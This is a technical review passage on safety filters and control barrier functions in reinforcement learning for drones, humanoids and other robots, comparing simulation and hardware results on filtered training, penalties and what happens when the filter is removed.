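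The first difficulty is that a network trained to imitate a filter can only approximate it. A filter that switches to full braking jumps suddenly between two actions, while standard neural networks are continuous and have to blend the two. The network must therefore either start braking earlier than necessary or brake too late in some states. Filters that make the smallest correction have no such jump in simple cases, but they have kinks exactly where an action stops being safe. A network can also match the filter closely on average and still be badly wrong in a few states, which is enough to cause a crash.

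Safety is also harder to verify when it is trained into the policy. If a separate filter is proved valid, the policy needs no proof, because the result holds for every action the policy proposes. Once training has merged the two, the proof must cover the whole network. A filter that simulates its fallback policy checks only one path from the current state in each cycle, whereas a verifier has to cover every state in advance. The filter's advantage is much smaller if it is learned, because it is then another unverified neural network.

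The third loss is the ability to reuse one filter across many tasks. If the safe behaviour exists only in the policy's parameters, training for a new task may overwrite it, so any test or proof has to be repeated.

Absorbing the filter into the policy can make decisions faster. For a team of 20 simulated robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' filter needed 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, while their distilled policy took 0.6 milliseconds on each robot. But the filter uses the positions and proposed actions of the whole team, while each distilled policy uses only information from near its own robot. The same local observations may require different corrections depending on what the robot's neighbours are about to do. In that case, no policy limited to local observations can reproduce the filter exactly.

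## Simulation experiments with the filter present, absent or removed

A policy can be optimal with its filter and still crash without it. Measuring how often this happens to trained policies requires experiments, which are easiest to run in simulation. Researchers can train the same robot with and without a filter, test every trained policy both ways and restart after each crash. However, simulation favours the filter, because the filter's model of the robot is usually accurate there.

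### Adding a filter to a finished policy

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated Crazyflie drone to fly a figure-eight. The drone earns up to 1 point per control step for staying near the reference path, so it can earn at most 250 in a five-second flight. It has to stay within limits on position, speed, tilt and rotation, which a predictive filter with a 20-step horizon enforces. They trained each version five times with PPO, a learning algorithm popular in robotics, and tested it from 100 starting states.

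A policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 222 on average when it flew without a filter and 200 when it flew with one. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the drone scores best by flying outside its limits. The figure-eight extends 2 m to each side, but the position limits are 5% tighter than that. If the drone follows a sine curve from side to side, it also has to reach 2π × 2/5 ≈ 2.5 m/s, which is above the 2 m/s speed limit.

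The rest of the loss comes from the mismatch between policy and filter. Policies trained with the filter on scored up to 214 with it, recovering 14 of the 22 lost points. A policy from otherwise ordinary training, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step outside the limits, scored 210 once the filter was added, recovering 10 points. The 4-point difference between the two approaches is small next to standard deviations of about 14. The penalty also removed most of the chattering. A measure of how abruptly the motor commands change fell from 16.4 to 4.7, compared with 7.5 for the best-scoring policy trained with the filter on.

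So an engineer who trains a policy with a well-chosen penalty might lose little by adding a filter after training, at least on this task. But the penalty is hard to choose. At a penalty of 1, the score with the filter added after training fell back to 199, and above 1 ordinary training no longer converged. Training with the filter was less sensitive to tuning, scoring between 211 and 214 as the weight on the filter's corrections varied from 0.1 to 10.

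Zhang and colleagues, who train a policy and a neural-network filter together, tried leaving the filter's effect out of the policy's training. The return fell because the policy no longer adapted to the filter. Safety also became slightly worse, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions and the filter then had poorer data to learn from. They also froze a trained filter and trained a new policy through it. The results were similar to those of joint training, so the filter could be reused.

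### Removing the filter

Yang and colleagues ran the clearest test of removing the filter. Their simulated robot is a point that controls its own velocity and must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, all in random positions. They trained it with the CBF filter alone, the barrier-based penalty alone, both, or neither, then tested each policy in 1,000 new environments.

The policy trained with the filter alone succeeded in 98.8% of runs with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. The latter is lower than the 51.4% for the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty, so training with the filter alone made the robot less safe without it than training with no safety measure. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 99.0% of runs with the filter on and 92.7% with it off.

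The success rate was 99.0% with the filter and 92.7% without it. Without the filter, there were therefore 73 failures per 1,000 runs instead of 10, about seven times as many. A robot that makes 100 trips a day would fail about once a day with the filter and about seven times a day without it. Because there were only 10 failures with the filter, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14.

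The policy that trained with the penalty and never had a filter succeeded in 91.9% of runs. The 0.8-point difference from 92.7% could easily be chance in a test of this size, so nearly all the safety that remains after the filter is removed seems to come from the penalty. The filter still prevented collisions during training and made learning faster, and it may have made the policy more robust. When the robot's velocity was randomly disturbed, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7% of runs without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues give one success rate per version, so it is hard to judge how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

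On the drone, the effect of removing the filter depended on how strongly Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had penalised its corrections during training. With a penalty weight of 1, the average score fell from 214 to 31 when they removed the filter. With a weight of 10, the average stayed at 211, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some of the unfiltered flights must have gone badly. Every policy in the study broke the limits without the filter, including those whose average score did not fall. The researchers conclude that the filter should stay on even after training with a penalty.

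Hamilton and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the same method could make agents depend on the filter in one task and not in another. Their main test was spacecraft docking, in which a small craft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. In two dimensions, PPO agents docked in 92% of runs with a filter that simulates its fallback policy, and the same agents docked in 34% without it. The drop was smaller for agents penalised for interventions, which docked in 73% of runs with the filter and 46% without. In three dimensions, penalised agents docked in 89% of runs with the filter and 92% without, so they did not depend on it for docking.

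Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that chance differences between training runs determine whether it develops. They cite the large standard deviations as evidence. The standard deviation of the success rate doesn't support this conclusion, because any yes-or-no outcome with a 34% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.47, the value they report. The returns are better evidence, because their standard deviation rose from 0.4 to 15 when the filter was off, which would fit a mixture of agents that depend on the filter and agents that don't.

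The other task, balancing a pendulum, was too easy to reveal much. PPO learned it with a discount factor of zero, which means it optimized only the immediate reward. After training, only the policies trained on the filter's actions instead of their own still needed interventions.

### Why the authors disagree

The table groups the results by whether the filter was present in training and in operation. In column (b), the rows without a penalty are ordinary policies with no safety measure. A dash means the comparison did not include that arrangement.

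| Task and measure | Penalty in training | (a) Filter added afterwards | (b) No filter at any time | (c) Filter kept | (d) Filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, return out of 250 (Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues) | None in (a) and (b), correction weight 1 in (c) and (d) | 200 | 222 | 214 | 31 |
| Same | Violation penalty 0.1 in (a) and (b), correction weight 10 in (c) and (d) | 210 | 222 | 211 | 211 |
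| Navigation, success (Yang and colleagues) | No | – | 51.4% | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Same | Yes | – | 91.9% | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| 2D docking, filter simulates fallback, success (Hamilton and colleagues) | No | – | – | 92% | 34% |
| Same | Yes | – | – | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, filter simulates fallback, success | No | – | – | 50% | 44% |
| Same | Yes | – | – | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking, filter uses a formula, success | No | 60% | 47% | 85% | 83% |
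| Same | Yes | 67% | 68% | 88% | 89% |
| Wheeled robot, violations in training (Oh and colleagues) | Run ends at a violation | – | Some | None with the stricter check | – |

The weight of the penalty explains much of the disagreement. On the drone, raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced the average loss of performance from almost total to none. Yang and colleagues also used a strong penalty, with a weight of 100. The weights are not comparable across the two studies, because one penalty applies to rotor thrusts and the other to velocities, but in both studies a strong penalty largely replaced the filter in its effect on average performance.

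The success measure matters just as much, because docking rates alone can make agents look independent of a filter they still need for safety. In two-dimensional docking, Hamilton and colleagues also tested a filter that checks a formula for the safe set instead of simulating its fallback. Agents trained with this filter and no penalty docked in 85% of runs with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke the speed limit in about 155 of 230 time steps. They had hardly learned to be safe, and docked by flying too fast. Penalised agents docked slightly more often, in 89% of runs, with only 1.2 violations in about 700 steps.

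The return does not reveal the problem either, since it was no better with the filter on (−22.5) than with it off (−18.3). The filter intervened 242 times per run, and the penalty of 0.001 per intervention accounts for only 0.24 of the lost points. The rest probably comes from a penalty of at least 0.1 for every step above the speed limit, so this filter seems to have acted only after the craft was slightly too fast. If so, the penalised agents in this test lost about a hundred times more per intervention than agents whose filter kept them below the limit. This may partly explain why Hamilton and colleagues found formula-based filters better at avoiding dependence.

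The task also affects the result. Yang and colleagues' point robot can stop instantly, so a small error near an obstacle is easy to correct at the next step. A drone has momentum, and its best-scoring path lies partly outside the limits, so maximizing the score always pushes the policy to propose unsafe actions.

Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL without its filter on harder tasks. They used three training runs and 100 test episodes for each, and varied the number of robots, what the robots could observe and whether the actions set velocity or acceleration.

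| Scene | Collisions, velocity control | Collisions, acceleration control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0–0.3% | 2.7–4.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 3.3–5.7% | 22.7–23.7% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 4.7–20.7% | 44.0–67.3% |

Removing the filter was more dangerous in every scene when the robots had momentum, and also when there were more of them. The collision rate alone can be misleading here too, because in the most crowded scene velocity-controlled robots with local observations collided in only 4.7% of episodes, but none reached its goal. The comparison puts CBF-RL at some disadvantage because Yang and colleagues designed it for a single robot.

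Gadipudi and colleagues' own policies, which copy the filter's actions in artificial near-collision states, had no collisions in 1,800 episodes when they used local observations. At 95% confidence, the true collision rate could be as high as about 0.17%. With full observations, the policies collided in up to 8.3% of episodes in the crowded scene. The collision-free result is the strongest simulation evidence that a policy can do without its filter, but the robots were disc-shaped with known dynamics, and the obstacles did not move.

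Finally, the studies have different goals. Hamilton and colleagues define the best training method as the one that produces the best agent without a filter, and by that standard an ordinary policy with a violation penalty performed best overall. If training itself had to be safe, they preferred filtered training with a penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues optimise the filtered robot and regard the policy's dependence on the filter as harmless as long as the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* likewise says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to cooperate with that particular filter. Yang and colleagues want to remove the filter because humanoids have little computing time to spare and their sensors give noisy estimates of the state. Gadipudi and colleagues want to remove it because their filter needs every robot's state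 and proposed action.

The measurements support keeping the filter if safety is the only concern. No study found that removing it made a robot clearly safer. In the cases where removal caused no visible loss, the studies used measures such as docking success or average return, which can hide safety violations.

### What the learning algorithm should record

When a filter changes an action, the learning algorithm can store either the proposed action or the executed one, and the wrong choice can ruin training. Krasowski and colleagues compared such choices in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey and benchmark. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues took their training changes from that paper.

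PPO learns by making its own good decisions more likely, so its calculation is wrong if the recorded actions came from the filter instead of its current policy. When Hamilton and colleagues recorded the formula-based filter's actions in two-dimensional docking, the agents never docked, with or without the filter. On the pendulum, the filter intervened about 28 times in 200 steps to keep it upright. Without the filter, the pendulum left the allowed range after 65 steps on average.

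Algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) can learn from actions that another controller chose. On the pendulum, SAC did equally well whichever action Hamilton and colleagues stored. In docking, SAC hardly ever succeeded in any version, with or without a filter. The environment's designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind, so these runs only weakly support Hamilton and colleagues' conclusion that filters help PPO more than SAC.

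SAC has a different problem when it stores the proposed action. Because of action aliasing, it can assign a high value to dangerous proposals whose consequences the filter always prevents. Gadipudi and colleagues avoid this by storing executed actions and using implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that evaluates only actions in its data. The policy then copies the recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected. But the filter keeps near-collision states out of the data, so training also needs the artificial ones.

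### Violations during training

During ordinary training, the drone broke a limit in 82.8% of time steps. Adding the filter, a penalty for its corrections and restricted starting states reduced this to 0.22%. Some violations remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the filter's limits with slack variables. A penalty for violations helped much less, lowering the share of time steps with violations only to 67.0% at its best setting.

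Two conditions exaggerate the contrast, though it is real, and Hamilton and colleagues had criticised both in earlier studies. Filtered training began only from states in which the filter could find a safe plan, while ordinary training began from any state within the limits, including some from which a violation was unavoidable. Runs also continued after a violation, so a drone that had left the permitted region could add to the count at every later step. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let runs continue because ending them at the first violation prevented ordinary training from converging.

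They also tested each change separately. Restricting the starting states without filtering actions considerably improved learning speed and final return. Some of the benefit of "filtered training" therefore comes from better starting states, which any method could use if there were a way to identify them. The drop in violations to near zero came from filtering the actions.

The filter's optimisation made each training step about five times slower, but the full method needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a score of 200. In simulation, it would therefore take about twice as much computing time. On a real drone, the steps themselves take most of the time, so needing fewer of them would probably matter more than the filter's computation.

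### Filtered training against cost budgets

The drone experiments cannot show whether filtered training is better than a CMDP method, because the CMDP method that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried, constrained policy optimization (CPO), did not converge on their task. Oh and colleagues made the comparison on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning.

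The robot is a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it has to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns the most reward by driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The experiments tested SAC with two filters, both based on a learned fallback policy. One filter relies on a learned safety value, while the other simulates the fallback for up to 100 steps and checks that the car can come to rest. The baselines were CPO and SAC without a filter, for which a violation ended the episode. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps per run in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

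In both tasks, the learned safety value led to fewer training violations than either baseline, and the simulating filter led to none. CPO had the most violations in Goal, and SAC without a filter had the most in Circle. The filtered policies also earned at least as much reward as the baselines. In Circle, the simulating filter gave a clearly higher return than the other methods and faster learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that, without the filter, a car trying to drive fast near a wall would spend much of its training crashing. In Goal, where the direct route is often clear, the filter made less difference to the speed of learning.

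A filter cannot improve the best safe policy, so the higher return with the filter in Circle means that the unfiltered methods had not found that policy. CPO was far from finished training when the step budget ran out. When Oh and colleagues trained it for longer, its return caught up in Goal. In Circle, its return matched that of ordinary SAC but stayed below that of the simulating filter.

SAC and CPO were not compared on equal terms. Oh and colleagues state that model capacity was the same for all methods, but according to their appendix the SAC policies had two layers of 256 neurons and CPO's had two layers of 64. CPO also learns only from its latest policy's data, whereas SAC reuses old data and usually needs fewer steps. A budget of 100,000 steps would therefore favour SAC regardless of how either method handles safety. Comparing SAC with and without a filter is more informative because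 the learning algorithm is the same.

The training budget in Oh and colleagues' experiments leaves out the preparation of the filter. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, which is 20 times the budget for the Goal task and 13 times the budget for Circle. The violation counts cover only the later training of the task policy. If the filter serves many tasks, the preparation per task becomes small, but these two tasks had different sensor inputs and different failure sets. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds for the learned safety value and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations, while they ran CPO exactly as released. Hamilton and colleagues had also criticised this kind of unequal tuning.

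The study's clearest result is that a good filter can prevent all violations in training without reducing the final return. The study does not measure filter dependence, because Oh and colleagues never removed the filter. The benchmark also gives no equations of motion, so the simulating filter had to look ahead in the simulator itself, which amounts to having a perfect model, an advantage that real robots lack.

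Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compared a filter with a Lagrangian penalty under more equal conditions in *Learning When to Act*. Their policy chooses both a motor command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals reduce communication but leave more time for something to go wrong. The filter predicts the robot's tilt at the end of the interval. If the tilt would be too large, a conventional controller takes over with the shortest interval. They then replaced this override with a Lagrangian penalty on the same prediction, keeping the same learning algorithm, DQN.

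On a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor in a vertical plane, the penalised policies chose intervals 21–52% shorter than the filtered ones. They also violated the constraint more, in up to 35.4% of cases on the quadrotor for the best saved version of the policy and 59.35% at the end of training. For the pendulum, the end-of-training figure averaged 43% with a standard deviation of 49 points over three training runs, so the penalty must have worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others. The filtered policies had no violations by design, because the filter replaces every action that would count as one. Their longer intervals are more interesting. The filter allowed the policy to explore long intervals without having to shorten them to avoid a penalty.

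The filter's advantage disappeared in a harder task. Haroon and colleagues used SAC instead of DQN on a quadrotor with twelve state variables, and neither the filtered nor the penalised policy had any violations. The penalised policy's intervals were slightly longer, at about 0.31 s compared with 0.30 s for the filtered policy, and the filter never intervened in the tests. A Lagrangian method can evidently match a filter in ordinary operation if the learning algorithm suits the task, but it has no fallback for situations it did not meet in training. The filter also lacked a proof for this drone, because its fallback controller failed the mathematical check at the shortest interval.

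Haroon and colleagues also tested policies "without" the filter, and intervals were 21–46% shorter on the three simpler robots. These policies had no filter during training either. The result is evidence that filtered training helped, but it does not measure the effect of removing the filter from a finished system.

### Learning the filter along with the policy

Every filter that kept training nearly free of violations in these studies relied on a model or a simulator that existed beforehand. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts with a definition of failure and some initial data, then repeats four steps:

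1. Train several neural networks to predict the robot's next state. Where their predictions are too uncertain, the model is unreliable.
2. Train a filter inside this learned model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions.
3. Train the policy through the filter, partly in the model and partly in the environment.
4. Add the new data from the environment and start again.

The filter is deliberately too strict at first, so it also blocks actions that are safe but unfamiliar. As the data grow, the reliable region expands and the filter can allow more actions.

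The filter separates permitted from forbidden actions with a single boundary. For a cart that can apply any force between −1 and 1, the filter network outputs one number u, whose sign determines which side of the boundary is permitted and whose size determines how strict the filter is. When u is positive, the force must be at least 2u − 1, so an output of 0.25 permits forces from −0.5 upwards and 0.75 permits forces from 0.5 upwards. The filter earns a reward for every step that remains safe and predictable, and a small penalty on the size of u discourages needless restrictions. When Eisele and colleagues left out this penalty, the filter was still safe but the policy earned less reward.

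The experiments compared Dyna-SAuR with a Lagrangian version of PPO, an earlier learned filter called DH-RL, and a model-based method that ignores safety. They used a cart that has to balance a pole while driving to a goal, and a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over ten training runs per method, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the others, and on the cart it never failed more than once per run. Among the methods that account for safety, it earned the highest return on the cart and matched Lagrangian PPO on the walker.

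The method that ignored safety achieved higher returns on both tasks. This does not contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, because a filter that avoids unfamiliar states is imperfect, and some of the extra return may have come from unsafe behaviour. On the walker, the reliable region grew little and performance stopped improving early. Eisele and colleagues say the main limitation is exploration in such high-dimensional systems.

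The failure count includes only mistakes made in the environment. Dyna-SAuR makes most of its mistakes inside its learned model, while Lagrangian PPO has to make them in the environment. This is the right way to count for a robot that learns on real hardware, because a fall inside the model does no damage. To allow for the initial data, Eisele and colleagues let the two methods that could not use it train for an equal number of steps before counting their failures. Collecting that data on a real walker might still involve falls.

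## Trials on drones, legged robots and humanoids

In simulation, the filter's model of the robot was usually accurate. A physical robot differs from any model, and its sensor readings are delayed and noisy. Because each physical trial takes time and may break something, most hardware studies use five to twenty trials per condition.

### Flying a drone with its filter on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new policies in a more detailed simulator that included the Crazyflie drone's onboard software, then flew them on a real drone. The drone had to complete a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. The policy chose the drone's roll and pitch angles 25 times per second, a predictive filter checked each choice over the next ten steps, and a motion-capture system measured the drone's position. The filter was on in every flight, so the trials compare ways to prepare a policy for a filter. Each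 policy flew five times from the same starting point, and the highest possible return was 375.

| Training | Average return (± standard deviation) | Abruptness of commands |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237 |
| No filter, penalty of 1 per violation | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 144 |
| Filtered, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 235 |
| Filtered, correction weight 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 200 |
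| Filtered, correction weight 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154 |

Filtered training raised the return by up to 52.6 points over the ordinary policy, but a penalty for violations raised it by 48.2 points without any filter in training. With five flights per policy, the 4.4-point difference would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, and the penalised policy also flew more smoothly. The policy clearly has to be prepared for its filter, but on this task the choice of method hardly mattered. The penalty that worked here, 1, did poorly in the earlier simulated task, so an engineer might not have found the right penalty in advance.

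The flights provide less evidence about safety than about performance. The filter used a linear model with six state variables, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured prediction errors as large as about 0.127. Because of a few large outliers, they set the filter's error bound at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. They also softened the limits so that the filter always had a solution. The mathematical guarantee therefore doesn't cover these flights, and the published results don't include the number of violations in flight.

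### Humanoids without a filter in operation

Yang and colleagues removed the filter before running their CBF-RL policies on a real Unitree G1. The policies, trained only in simulation, control the robot's 12 leg joints 50 times per second.

In the first test, an operator commanded the robot to walk into obstacles. The robot located them with a depth camera, treated them as cylinders and changed its velocity to avoid them. It then climbed stairs made of wooden pallets, with 14 cm steps. It couldn't see the stairs and relied on its joint and balance sensors. Outdoors, it climbed two concrete staircases with steps of 14 and 15 cm. In the hardest test, indoors, the steps were 30 cm high. A policy trained without the CBF terms caught its feet on the steps and stumbled, while the CBF-RL policy climbed up and down.

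These demonstrations show that a humanoid can do these things without a filter. Yang and colleagues did not report how many runs they made or how many ended in a collision or fall, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. They compared the two policies only on the high stairs, and even there it is unclear whether the other policy had the same additional rewards for lifting its feet and landing them gently. They also did not test the robot with a filter on, so the trials don't measure the effect of removing it.

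In the follow-up study *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) trained the G1 humanoid to dodge balls. During training, the simulator calculates the clearance between the ball and every part of the robot's body, and the reward penalises the worst violation of the barrier condition. The trained policy uses only joint and balance sensors and a head-mounted depth camera. The software reduces the camera image to 16 × 9 pixels and blanks out everything except the ball. People threw 20 balls at the robot from the front, and it dodged 19, counting a touch on any part of the body as a hit.

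The barrier probably contributed only a little to this result. In simulation, a motionless robot avoided 4% of the throws, a policy without the barrier term avoided 86%, and the policy that later ran on the robot avoided 90%. The physical trials had no comparison policy, and 20 throws would have been too few to distinguish 86% from 90%, which would take about 1,000 throws per policy.

### How a safe correction can upset balance

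A humanoid must avoid falling over, a constraint that largely doesn't affect drones or wheeled robots. Suppose that half of a standing robot's mass is in its upper body and that its centre of mass is 5 cm in front of its heels. If a filter moves the upper body back by 12 cm to keep it away from a shelf, the centre of mass moves back by 6 cm. This puts it behind the heels, and the robot tips over unless it takes a step. The barrier function for the shelf still improves, because it measures only the distance to the shelf.

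One possible remedy is a second barrier function that keeps the centre of mass above the feet. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, tested this on a simulated robot copying an impossibly steep forward lean from a dance routine. A standard CBF filter satisfied the balance condition mathematically by lifting the feet off the ground, because its model allowed every joint to move freely. When they held the feet in place but left the filter's model unchanged, the robot violated the constraints.

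Their own filter includes the contact between feet and floor in its model. The filters described so far minimise the change in the action itself, ‖u − uₚ‖², whereas this one minimises a weighted sum of the resulting changes in the forces under the feet, the motion of the hands and centre of mass, and the posture of the remaining joints. Two corrections of equal size in motor torque can therefore give very different sums, and the filter selects the one that disturbs the robot's footing less.

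When a simulated humanoid walks towards a bar at head height, it can lean backwards or crouch forwards. Both increase the distance to the bar, but leaning backwards ends in a fall. A CBF filter uses only the current rate of change, so it cannot distinguish the motion that avoids a fall from the one that causes it. If an obstacle approaches a robot that is standing still, a filter that keeps both feet planted has no solution. Morton and colleagues add a simpler barrier for the robot's position on the floor, which triggers a step when necessary. They describe this as safe in most cases but not guaranteed.

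Morton and colleagues tested the filter on a real G1 with a fast downward chop towards a table. The filter can act before the policy, by changing the reference motion that the policy follows, or after it, by changing the motor commands. Filtering the commands was enough in simulation, but on the real robot the hand slightly overstepped the limit when it moved fast, which they attribute to errors in the model. Filtering only the reference was not enough either, because the policy overshoots even a safe reference. They recommend filtering both. The published hardware results cover one motion under four conditions, without a stated number of repetitions.

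### Adapting a pretrained humanoid to its filter

Mohnot and colleagues used this filter in the fine-tuning study from October 2026. They started with *trackers*, policies that make a humanoid follow a reference motion, and identified three ways in which a tracker trained without a filter is poorly suited to running with one.

The first is a *dynamics mismatch*. The tracker learned how the body responds to the tracker's commands, but the filter changes those commands. In one simulated run, the filter moved the torso away from an obstacle, and the tracker responded with a sharp forward bend and a raised knee. Raising the knee changed which feet were on the ground, which the filter's model depends on. The hand then reached a second obstacle while the robot was still recovering, so the filter also altered the recovery.

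An *objective mismatch* arises when the reference motion passes through an obstacle. The filter keeps the hand out of the obstacle, the tracker registers an error and pushes forward again, and the arm oscillates. Training with the filter on is not enough to prevent this because of action aliasing, where pushing hard and pushing gently produce the same executed motion and the same reward.

Finally, there is an *information mismatch* between the filter and a tracker that cannot observe a ball near the hand's path. Until the filter intervenes, the tracker receives identical inputs whether the ball is slightly to the left or slightly to the right of the path. It must therefore act identically in both cases, although the safe adjustments are in opposite directions, and no penalty can teach it to tell the cases apart.

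Their method, CoFiT, fine-tunes the tracker with the filter on and gives it the missing information. The filter's condition is linear in the motor torques, and the torques are linear in the policy's action a, so the condition can be written as

vᵀa + β ≥ 0.

The vector v is the direction in which changing the action helps most, and β is the margin when the action is zero. If v = (0.6, −0.8) and β = −0.2 for a robot with two joints, the action has to satisfy 0.6a₁ − 0.8a₂ ≥ 0.2. The tracker receives v and β for the nearest constraint, together with the barrier value and its rate of change. In simulation, v or β alone was no better than no information, which makes sense, since the tracker needs both the direction from v and the distance from β. The filter already calculates these numbers, so giving them to the tracker adds little computation.

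CoFiT also gives the tracker a history of the last ten steps, including the filter's corrections, and adds three penalties. Two are similar to those in CBF-RL: one for the size of the correction and one for proposals that violate the condition. The third applies when the filter can't find a solution and has to relax a constraint. All new connections start at zero, so the tracker initially behaves exactly as it did before.

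A real G1 robot had to reach along a path that led into a basketball. Each of the four policies attempted this motion ten times. Motion capture gave the filter the positions of the ball and the robot's pelvis. The filter was on in every trial, and the comparison policies had received additional training without it.

| Tracker | Further training | Time in violation | Average position error | Trials stopped by an operator |
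|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2 | Without filter | 46.9% | 9.4 cm | 5 of 10 |
| TWIST2 | CoFiT | 8.1% | 7.6 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC | Without filter | 7.6% | 5.5 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC | CoFiT | 5.2% | 12.2 cm | 0 of 10 |

CoFiT cut TWIST2's time in violation by 83%. Operators stopped half of the comparison trials, which added a filter to the finished policy, because the robot was thrashing violently. Adding a filter to a finished policy can therefore create a new danger while guarding against another, but this depends on the policy. Operators stopped none of SONIC's trials with the same filter. SONIC's improvement in safety was smaller and could be due to chance. CoFiT also more than doubled SONIC's position error, possibly because this tracker receives no feedback about its position in the room.

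The physical trials don't show which part of CoFiT matters. In simulation, fine-tuning TWIST2 with the filter on and no other change reduced the time in violation only from 23.8% to 19.3%. Adding the constraint information reduced it to 5.0%, and then adding the penalties reduced it to 1.7%. Leaving the filter on during training would probably have achieved much less than full CoFiT on the real robot too. Even with CoFiT, the real robot spent 8% of the time in violation with its filter running, so the filter was far from a guarantee.

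### Learned filters on a robot hand and a robot dog

Chuang and colleagues ran by far the largest of these hardware studies, with 4,800 goals and 13.3 hours of operation. They tested two policies, one with motion capture and one with a wrist camera, each with and without the residual filter that reduces drops. Each of the four combinations attempted 50 consecutive goals with each of four objects in each of six wrist orientations. All four attempted the same sequence of goals.

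With motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops, but the hand reached 44 fewer goals, or about four missed goals for each drop avoided. With the wrist camera, the hand missed about one and a half goals for each drop avoided. Missing goals to avoid drops is worthwhile when the object is fragile, but not when a fall would do no damage. With motion capture, the filter also extended the average time to the first drop from 334 to 465 seconds, although runs ended after 500 seconds, which limited how high this average could go.

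The filter still helped in a situation outside its training. When the arm swung the hand around while the hand rotated an object, the object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without. However, in 3 of the 10 filtered trials with the light bulb held high above the palm, the hand kept hold of the bulb but stopped turning it. The filter seemed to interfere when the hand had to pick things up or work against a fixed object. The robot placed a duck upright in 3 of 10 attempts with the filter and 7 of 10 without, and it screwed in a light bulb in 3 of 5 attempts with the filter and 4 of 5 without. The filter had learned to prevent drops in free space, where a bulb never catches in a socket. There were too few of these trials to establish that the filter did harm.

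*Turning Safety into Competence*, the study of competing robots, tested a policy that was trained with a learned filter and kept the filter at runtime. A Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, played against a person. The attacker had to reach a line before time ran out, and the robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Trackers on the robot and the person measured their positions, and the policy and filter ran on a small Jetson computer 50 times per second. Each method played ten games in each role.

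| Method | Attacking: scored | Attacking: safe | Defending: held out | Defending: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training, filter kept | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Training runs end at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty in the reward | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrangian method | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The filtered robot was safe in 17 of its 20 games and the penalised robot in 8, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The second method was safe in 14 games, and the difference between it and the filtered robot could easily be due to chance. The CPO policy committed no violations, but it wandered across the field and never stopped the attacker, which is why safety and success need to be reported together.

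None of the other four methods had a filter in these games, so the result combines the benefit of the filter with the benefit of training with it. The researchers separated these effects only in simulation, where adding the same filter to the other policies after training made them safer but hardly better at winning. The tournament between robots also took place only in simulation.

The human opponent is another uncontrolled factor. The person reached 2.1 m/s against the filtered attacker but 0.7 m/s against the Lagrangian one. The researchers take this as a sign that the filtered robot faced tougher opposition. The person may also have moved more slowly against the Lagrangian robot because there was little reason to chase it after it fell.

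### Why designers still move safety into training

Designers of humanoids often prefer training to a filter, partly because a filter needs a model. *SHIELD* (2025), which describes a filter for a walking humanoid, points out that accurate models are not available for complex humanoids in unstructured surroundings. Its filter therefore changes the command for where to walk and leaves the joints to the walking policy. It also learns from data how the robot deviates from a simplified model. Training avoids part of the problem. The barrier can still come from the simplified model, while the policy practises on a simulated robot with all its joints, where a motion that satisfies the barrier but causes a fall earns a low reward.

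Sensor noise is a second reason to train a policy to act safely rather than filter its actions. If the measured distance to a wall is off by up to 5 cm, the speed limit set by a CBF filter with α = 2 fluctuates by up to 0.1 m/s in either direction, and a legged robot has to adjust to each change without losing its footing. Yang and colleagues argue that a policy can instead learn to choose safe actions directly from noisy observations.

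The strongest filter in the dodgeball study needs the exact position and speed of the ball, which the robot's camera cannot provide. In simulation, where this information was available, the filter raised the success rate of a policy trained with the same barrier from 83% to 97% when the robot started afresh for each throw, and from 76% to 90% when it had to walk back to its place between throws.

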